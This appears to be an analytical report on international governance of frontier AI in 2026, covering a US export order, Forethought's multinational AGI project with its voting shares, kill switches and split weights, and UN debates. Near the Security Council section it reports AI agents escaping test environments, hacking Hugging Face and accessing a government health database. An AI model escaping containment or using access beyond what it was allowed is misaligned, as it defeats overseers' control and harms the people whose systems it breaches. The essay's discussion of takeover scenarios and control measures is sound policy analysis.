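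The idea had begun as a promise to allies but had become an American list with secret rules. Omran Sharaf, a senior official of the United Arab Emirates, had wanted strategic partners to help set the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### The European agency's wait for Mythos

Days before the order, Anthropic was discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (The Next Web, 2026). ENISA could not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, more than two months after Lutnick lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

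Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release, but the company did not give it Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June order was no longer in force by then. A foreign government can therefore lose early access to a model without a public decision it could challenge, and it may not know whether the company or Washington made the choice.

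### Compared with a veto over domain names

The American veto over the root was slow, because it applied only to changes that ICANN had already approved. After the American letter about .xxx in 2005, ICANN took 19 months to reject the domain. Lutnick's order took effect within hours, and the G7 leaders did not discuss it until both models had been off for three days. Foreign users also had no backup comparable to a DNS resolver's stored answers, because every request to Fable 5 went through Anthropic's servers.

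A veto over a new domain also harmed fewer people, because nobody was using the name yet. The June order took away a product that people and businesses already relied on. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that sales platforms and programming tools might have switched to the newest model automatically, so some customers may not have known they relied on it. Even so, most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 the same evening. Deleting a working country domain such as .fr, which the United States never attempted, would have been far worse, since it would have disabled banks, email and public services together. In June, the cyber defenders who had been using Mythos 5 probably lost the most.

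Americans also lost access to the models, which may have helped foreigners because it gave American customers, security experts and members of Congress a reason to press for a quick reversal. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers now advise companies to work out which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If companies do so, a future order could spare Americans, and far fewer of them would have a reason to oppose it. Deleting a domain, by contrast, would always have hurt Americans too, because they would have lost the foreign sites under it.

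The biggest difference is that a government that lost Fable 5 could turn to another model without the disruption that a second root would cause. Open-weight models are the safest substitutes, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has already downloaded. The American framework explicitly leaves them alone once their developers have released them. They also weakened the case for the order, because a hostile intelligence service could have reproduced Amazon's findings with Kimi K2.7.

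But the substitutes were weakest in the capability governments most wanted. Anthropic said no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is why ENISA kept waiting for it. OpenAI, the obvious alternative supplier, was also subject to the American government and restricted its own new models two weeks later. Kimi was free of American control, but it was Chinese, and many countries lack the chips and data centres needed to run a large open model.

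European researchers disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, which is expensive, though the order made it easier to defend. Others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. That approach depends on the United States keeping its word, and Lutnick had just reserved the right to change his mind. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the administration had badly damaged its own strategy of spreading American AI abroad by strengthening the desire for national alternatives in the countries it hoped to win as customers.

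## Proposals for a single international project to build advanced AI

Allied governments had no vote on the June order. Some researchers propose giving them a vote before far more powerful systems exist, by making them part-owners of the only project allowed to build such systems. Forethought, a research group, has developed the idea in detail, including shareholdings and a draft treaty. The main author, the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the proposal as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research. He is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

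### How a project could become a world government

Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's membership and voting rules would then serve as a constitution for everyone, including people outside the project. The argument depends on four premises.

First, the project has to control its AI. Forethought assumes that developers can make AGI follow written instructions, and that the project's governing board would fill gaps in those instructions and decide on changes. Either assumption could fail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* treats controlling systems smarter than people as an open research problem that researchers may not solve in the next few years. The board would also have little control if the people running the project ignored it, and Forethought warns that the head of a company with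 AGI could outwit the board.

AGI then has to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by taking over the work of improving AI. How far this goes depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts, and how much of it the project can do without outside help. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow it, and competitors could catch up. MacAskill has moved some way towards this objection, writing in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he has become "more hesitant" about such a project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that the speed-up from better software alone would be fairly modest, and that companies would have enough commercial reason to make AI do what people want.

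The case for a single project also depends on superintelligence giving whoever controls it power over everyone else. Forethought imagines a project that automates 99 percent of the economy, quickly builds its own army, and disarms other powers without bloodshed, though it calls this scenario speculative. Even with a brilliant plan, building an army takes factories, materials and time, and a country with nuclear weapons could use that time to bargain.

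Finally, the project would have to become too strong to stop before anyone stopped it. A company's home government could take it over, and foreign governments could threaten war or a chip embargo to demand a copy of a national project's model. Forethought notes that such threats would work less well against a group of governments, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. The multinational project it proposes would therefore make a world government more likely, but make it less likely that one country would run it. A state outside the group might reasonably prefer an American project, which other countries could restrain, to an alliance too strong for anyone to restrain.

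Forethought claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to affect the design of a project, not that it is probable. That conclusion is fair, and much of it holds even if the later premises are false. Even without an army, a project with a monopoly on frontier AI could still cut off foreign users, as the United States did in June.

### An AI system as the ruler

Some people expect a sufficiently powerful AI to make government unnecessary. *Who will be in charge once alignment is achieved* describes their view that the AI could optimize human welfare by making all the important decisions, and compares this view to the Marxist idea of the "withering away of the state".

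Governments disagree about what human welfare is, so someone would have to define it before the AI could optimize it. In Forethought's draft treaty, members would vote on limits to the AI's instructions, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. If members could later change the instructions, they would still be governing, with the AI carrying out their decisions. If nobody could change them, any mistake would be permanent, and later generations would be bound by instructions they had no part in writing.

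A foreign government would also need to know that the AI followed the published instructions. Although anyone can download and check the root zone, inspecting a large model's weights cannot yet rule out a loyalty that its builders secretly trained into it. Governments would therefore have to trust the people who built the AI as well as accept those who wrote its instructions.

### Nine founders and a hundred shares

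MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The plan leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, in the hope that China might join later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a basic bargain in which other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States would run the project from day to day.

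| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All states in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% | Only for states |

The eight other founders have about 420 million people between them, more than the United States, but they would have less than a third as many votes. MacAskill proposes this split because he assumes that the project cannot succeed without the United States, which would not accept less influence. Founders would also pay in proportion to their shares. If a training run cost $1 trillion, which he expects by the end of the decade if current trends continue, the other founders would owe about $19 billion each on average.

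With 52 percent of the vote, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, which need two thirds, include choosing the company to build the AI, setting limits on its instructions, releasing a model or its weights, excluding a would-be member, and amending the treaty.

If all 100 shares count, a two-thirds majority requires 66.7, and the nine founders together have 67. The United States could block any major decision alone. One dissenting founder of average size could also block one, unless states that had bought shares made up the difference. But if states bought all 23 percent on sale and sided with the United States, together they would have 75 percent and could outvote the other eight founders.

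Companies may also buy some of those shares but would get no votes. Forethought's draft treaty leaves open whether shares without votes still count towards the total, and who is in charge depends on the answer.

| Shares that count | Total | American percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0 |
| All except the 10 for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5 |
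| The founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6 |

Once shares worth 22 percent of the equity have no vote and don't count toward the total, the United States alone has two thirds of the votes. The draft refers to two thirds of "vote share", which most naturally means two thirds of existing votes. Forethought would sell the 23 percent in stages, so much of it would have no owner at first, and the United States might initially be able to pass any measure alone.

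In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five partners to pass a decision, and any four founders could block it. The draft treaty omits this rule. As worded, it might allow the United States to amend the treaty alone and remove the ban on an AI loyal to one country. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished draft, but the other founders would be relying on this rule more than on any other.

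### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill also proposes physical controls to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists, because voting rights offer little protection if the country with the data centres can ignore a vote.

The leaders of the founding countries would share the kill switches, but he does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could halt the project by itself, and so could anyone who blackmailed its prime minister or hacked its switch. If several leaders had to act together, the project would be safer from sabotage but slower to stop in an emergency. Bostrom mentions a similar arrangement, in which a set number of keyholders could jointly disable important AI hardware.

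MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches altogether. He offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only that share. The other founders could then damage the project but not stop it, since the United States would keep its own chips and might be able to carry on alone.

The founders might divide the key to the encrypted weights using Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical method. Any six founders could combine their pieces to recover the key, but fewer than six would learn nothing about it. This would protect a stored copy well. But computers have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computing would take place in the United States. Soldiers who took over a working data centre might be able to copy the weights from its machines without asking any keyholder.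 Secure chips could make that harder, but the other founders would have to trust the chips' designer, quite possibly an American company.

### Would several governments prevent a dictatorship?

Forethought uses a deliberately simple calculation to support shared control. If there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to rule as an autocrat, a project under one leader has a 20 percent chance of an attempted takeover. If four governments have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent.

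That figure is right for four particular governments. If any four of the nine founders would do, many more conspiracies are possible, and the chance that at least four leaders have such ambitions is 8.6 percent. But the plan is stricter when the six-founder rule applies, because a major decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. On the same assumptions, the chance of enough ambitious leaders is then about 0.2 percent, close to Forethought's figure.

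Without that rule, the result depends on how the shares are counted. If the United States alone has two thirds of the votes, one government is enough and the chance returns to 20 percent. Under every version, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, and these could include decisions, such as those on staffing and security, that would help someone prepare a takeover.

The calculation also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. But democracies influence one another, and a war or a frightening AI accident could push several of them towards emergency rule at once. If there were a 5 percent chance of a crisis that turned every leader into a would-be autocrat, the risk with four particular governments would be about 5 percent, roughly thirty times Forethought's estimate. Shared control would still be much safer than control by one leader, but adding more governments would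 hardly reduce the risk further.

### What the original Intelsat did

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and a purely American system would have undermined both aims. Without foreign pressure, it committed to a joint network. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realized they lacked the technology and negotiated together for the best terms they could get. The Americans kept the UN and the developing countries out of the talks because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote per state.

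Members signed interim terms in August 1964. Votes were based on estimated use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60 percent. A cap on newcomers' shares ensured that the United States would always keep more than half. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

The other members still had some protection. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, on which the supporters of a decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The United States could not act alone on these matters, but the other members could not overrule it. For some of these matters, the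 margin fell to 8.5 votes if members still disagreed after sixty days, and Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply that many without the Europeans. The drafters of an AI treaty could copy this rule to solve the problem of shares without votes, because it requires the largest member to win support from others whatever the total number of votes.

The 1964 terms also required the members to negotiate permanent terms, open to every ITU member, by a target date of 1 January 1970. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so delay favoured the Americans. They still gave up a lot: COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979, and the treaty made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

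The United States lost its sole veto under the new voting rules, which are reproduced in *Article IX* on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A decision on substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

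MacAskill hopes for a similar development in AI. His treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States accepted weaker terms for satellites partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and it had already chosen the type of satellite it wanted. If AGI brings the power that Forethought predicts, the country in control would be at its strongest when the new talks were due. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. The United States was 16 years late in keeping its promises about the root, even though far less was at stake.

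Under a proposal in another paper in Forethought's series, the talks would start sooner. When AI reached certain levels of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short compared with the negotiations over Intelsat's permanent terms, which ran from 1969 to 1971.

Intelsat never needed a permanent ban on competition. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and then undersea fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatized it in 2001. An intergovernmental remnant, ITSO, still exists. In 2007 its member states voted to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies they regard as their common heritage, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). Such decisions need two thirds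 of the states present and voting, regardless of their size or investment. The permanent terms of 1973 created the assembly that makes these decisions and gave every state one vote in it, but left daily management to the governors, whose votes depended on use of the system.

### American, UN and corporate projects

A purely American project would need no treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to force companies to accept government contracts and to direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far this power goes. The report recommends a supervisory board with legal authority from Congress. Such a board might restrain the project,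 but it would answer only to Americans. The report also recommends a plan for using any decisive advantage without taking away adversaries' sovereignty or provoking them to retaliate, but says this may be impossible.

A UN project would have the best claim to represent everyone. Forethought expects deadlock in the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, and doubts that the Americans would give up so much power. Bostrom adds that such bodies are often slow, and that secrets would be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries.

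Forethought also argues that including the whole world would add little, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to think about the diversity of moral views among those in charge, but it has no bearing on whether governments would consent. The billions left out have governments, some with nuclear weapons, that can refuse to cooperate.

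Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, would let foreigners buy shares in one or more AI companies, most likely American. He calculates that this would be less unequal than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts an American project at 0.96 and world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. But the share ownership figures measure wealth, and votes can be distributed quite differently. In his example, some shares carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000, and the company's founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, its owner would outvote all the other shareholders. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrations.

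Discussing the proposal, Bostrom called it "something of a dual veto structure", since both the company and its host government would have to favour a step before it could happen. Foreign governments would have no veto. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) rates the concentration of power as low in the version with one company and medium in an Intelsat for AGI. The rating for the one-company version seems too low, because foreign shareholders could not stop the host government from giving the company orders.

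Critics also doubt that the United States can credibly promise not to seize a successful AI company. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American financial assets, such as bonds, shows that investors trust the country's commitments. But a promise to pay interest is much easier to keep than a promise to leave a decisive military technology in private hands. The June order also did not require taking anyone's property, so a ban on nationalization would not have protected foreign users. According to Algon, Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward the founders and early investors who made AI more dangerous. Bostrom answers that governments could tax their gains more heavily.

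Foreign governments can buy shares within months under existing law, while a treaty would probably take years. The shares would give them part of the profits and some votes, but they would need a separate agreement to guarantee access to the models.

### Which outsiders would agree?

Under MacAskill's plan, non-member states would be in good standing if they did not train frontier models without permission and did not attack members. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a small share of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

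Many countries with no hope of building frontier AI would probably accept a single project, because they would give up little by doing so. Intelsat offers a precedent. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* lists Algeria, Ghana, India and Indonesia among the parties to the 1964 Intelsat arrangements, though the Americans had kept developing countries out of the original talks. But those countries were buying a telephone service, could leave on three months' notice, and did not have to promise to give up a technology that might decide their security.

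The financial offer is also small. If every UN member were in good standing, each would get about 0.03 percent of the equity from half of the reserved 10 percent, and the other half would be divided in proportion to population. India would get about 0.9 percent in all, possibly with no vote. That might persuade a small state, but India could hope to do better by developing its own models or bargaining for a founder's seat.

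France would have a similar reason to hold out. It could buy shares, on its own or through the European Union, but it would have neither a key to the weights nor access to the kill switches, while Germany and the Netherlands would have both. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. A coalition without France would be weaker. Taiwan has more bargaining power than its place in the plan suggests, because the project would depend on its chip factories. Forethought offers it the chance to invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount, which is poor compensation for being excluded from the founders' decisions.

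China would find an American-led project harder to accept than any other country would. It would have to stop its own frontier training while the project continued, and the members would decide whether it was in good standing. Even if it bought every share on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects for now even if they can invest in an American one, but he can imagine China stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race would put humanity at extreme risk. In that case, China might agree to stop because it feared the AI, without believing that the project had any right to decide for it.

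The promise to respect sovereignty is the weakest part of the offer, because no outsider could enforce it if AGI made the project as powerful as Forethought fears. A government that believes this forecast therefore has good reason to distrust the project, and one that does not believe it has little reason to give up its own models.

More governments might accept a project that demanded less of them. In another paper in Forethought's series, MacAskill proposes that a project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially automating AI research, and leave others free to develop the rest. The draft treaty partly takes this approach. Members could train models using more than 10^27 computing operations if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the models would not meaningfully automate AI research. France or India could then keep its own AI industry. However, MacAskill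 is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, and governments would still have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

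## What governments said about a world AI authority in 2026

In September 2026, 22 political leaders suggested exploring an international institution that, unlike Forethought's project, would not own the most capable AI. The United States rejected the idea of any such authority, and China did not sign. A government risks little by making speeches and declarations, so what it promised is better evidence of what it would accept than how warmly it spoke.

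### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting foreign colleagues that month, after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of AI development. He said that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in (NTB, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

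On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint text, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
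- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds of ability.

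Such an institution would deal only with rules and checking that developers followed them. It would not train models, hold their weights or decide which countries could use them. The leaders did not promise to pay for it, join it or obey it. They also called for "mandatory" testing but did not promise to pass laws requiring it.

The 22 signers came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders from only eight of the European Union's 27 members signed. Four of the nine countries that Forethought wants as founders of its project signed (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands).

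Other leaders could still endorse the text. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, so either one more had joined or the count was wrong. She listed the main absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

Some of the absent countries were still pursuing international AI governance in other ways. Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In November it signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers international AI governance. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the subject.

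The absence of the United States and China matters more, because verification requires access to the developers. The signers could test models sold in their own countries, but could not send inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories.

Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the call had no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reports in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. He was right. Although the leaders risked almost nothing by signing, they agreed only to "explore" an institution, which suggests that fewer would have signed a firmer commitment.

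### The American refusals

The United States had rejected the idea well before the call. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated this at the India AI Impact Summit 2026. New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reports that he urged other countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology.

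American officials were open to some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and said talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The United States could choose its partners in such talks and leave at any time.

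Helberg set out the American alternative on 25 June at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. He criticized governments that wanted to build and control every layer of their technology at home. He said they should aim instead for "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Under his approach, trusted partners would specialize, cooperate and compete.

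IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported the accompanying declaration on AI opportunity. About as many countries had leaders on the Finnish and Norwegian list three months later, so neither side could claim to represent most of the world.

The timing weakened Helberg's argument. On the day he advised governments against building everything themselves, Fable 5 was offline worldwide because of Lutnick's order. A country that specialized as he suggested would depend on American suppliers for whatever it did not build itself, and would have no say over any similar order in the future.

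President Trump was blunter at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Finnish and Norwegian call, dismissing international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (AFP, 2026, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*).

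A week later, on 29 September, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. It encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the auditor reports to a committee, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House of Representatives mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not specify any.

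This pledge gives foreign governments nothing they can enforce. In 1998 the United States also preferred private coordination to an intergovernmental body, but ICANN at least had an advisory committee where other governments could object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed their own private standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen complains that the rest of the world is absent from these meetings.

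### China's position

China publicly supports global governance of AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that major powers should not use their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also called for more open-source cooperation and for public regulation of technology companies.

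In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. At the Pax Silica summit, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of dispelling "the myth of AI global governance", grouping the "so-called" organization with the UN.

Fu's words would appeal to many countries without frontier models, but China has not shown how far it would submit to the governance it recommends. It did not sign a call that proposed only to explore verification. It may have declined because European leaders drafted the text, or because it did not want inspectors in its laboratories. Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, but this gives other countries no say in what the companies train next or withhold.

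While Chinese and US officials disagreed in New York, President Xi Jinping was travelling to Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and had few details. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both the channel and the dialogue.

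Within days of rejecting or declining to sign proposals for a wider authority, the two governments were therefore willing to warn each other about accidents. The channel does not require either of them to accept inspection, slow down or give a third country a vote.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to arrange a briefing on frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

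The background was a series of break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July a group of OpenAI agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, disclosed that another OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

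Four guests from science and industry briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their requests:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are.
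- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, and wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the control.

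None of these requests was for a single developer. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that the power of AI should not be concentrated in one company or country (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Six days later, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the White House lunch, and the pledge there gave no role to foreign governments or the UN.

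The Council's permanent members disagreed sharply. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's Ed Miliband said governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent a disaster. Kratsios replied that fears about control did not justify pausing development or creating new global structures, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners, but did not offer them a say in decisions about it.

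Russia's position differed from China's and the West's. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. He accepted international dialogue if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and took place between governments. Russia had made similar demands about the internet. Such demands would deny an equal role to the companies that run frontier AI.

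Smaller states also saw a role for the Council. Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability fell within the Council's responsibility, and warned against both too much regulation and too little. But the permanent members' wide disagreement at the meeting supported Forethought's expectation that vetoes would deadlock the Council.

### Four objections

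Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks from eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Eleven governments are too few to measure world opinion, but their remarks and those of the great powers together contain four objections that a single AI steward would have to answer.

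India's objection was about sovereignty. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to "shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. An international project that banned rival frontier models would take this right away, however many votes it gave India. The United States and Russia also objected to losing sovereignty, but they were mainly defending their right to make their own rules.

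Other governments feared being excluded from making the rules or from using the technology. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted Africa to help write them. A treaty that nine founders wrote before inviting others to join would not meet Mottley's standard, though her standard does not require a veto for every country.

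Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo were more concerned about access. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Bangladesh asked for affordable technology and training, and Congo supported a proposed fund to build capacity in poorer countries.

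A steward could satisfy governments that want AI resources without satisfying those that want a say over the rules. Cheap access to a model would help a Bangladeshi hospital but give Bangladesh no say over the rules, and a vote on the rules would not supply chips or trained staff. Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals, which may give them some bargaining power, though probably much less than the Netherlands has through its chipmaking machines, since buyers can find some minerals elsewhere.

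Nigeria and Argentina worried about lost growth. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". He acknowledged that AI could be used in war, but emphasized health care, farming, education and productivity. A steward might persuade Nigeria by sharing useful AI cheaply. Argentina would be harder to persuade, because President Javier Milei objected to giving anyone the power to limit what others create. He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. If Argentina rejected a steward's strict rules, companies could try to move there to avoid them.

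The remaining objection was distrust of the host. China suspected the United States of seeking hegemony, while American officials rejected both the UN and an organization based in Shanghai. Moving the headquarters would only change which government distrusted it. A small neutral country might be a better host for an office that collects incident reports, but it would be a less convincing host for a frontier model, because a stronger state could seize the model or threaten the country.

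Some governments wanted firm global rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. A convention would be a treaty, so it would go further than the call his foreign minister had signed the day before. Japan instead pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing set of voluntary principles, and offered to host a summit. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to ensure that everyone received the basic benefits of AI.

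### What governments bound themselves to

Almost none of this produced an obligation. The main agreements and declarations of autumn 2026 had different signers but were all weak.

| Document | Who accepted it | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | 22 leaders | Requests for testing, common standards and a possible institution | Laws, money or a deadline |
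| US–China agreement, 26 September | Two governments | An incident channel and a dialogue | Inspection, or a role for other countries |
| White House pledge, 29 September | AI executives and Trump | Internal controls and outside audits | Reports to a public authority |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Deadlines or common risk limits |

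Warning others about serious incidents had the widest support. The 22 leaders asked for such warnings, the Paris signers promised them, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other. Governments have an interest in learning about accidents, and a warning system leaves every state free to build its own AI. Australia's experience also shows why warnings are needed. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Australian break-in in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

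Fewer governments supported inspections, and none proposed in these statements to hand its frontier models to an international owner. This pattern is stronger evidence against a single AI steward than any one speech. The United States refused an authority that would only set and check rules, so it would be even less likely to accept one that took over its companies' models. The other governments' silence on ownership is weaker evidence, because nobody had formally asked them about it.

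The Paris Call was the only one of the four documents that both governments and AI companies signed as partners. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because developers signed, testing of their models could start without a treaty, but a reluctant company could easily use the words "where appropriate" as an excuse not to take part.

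### The UN's panel and dialogue

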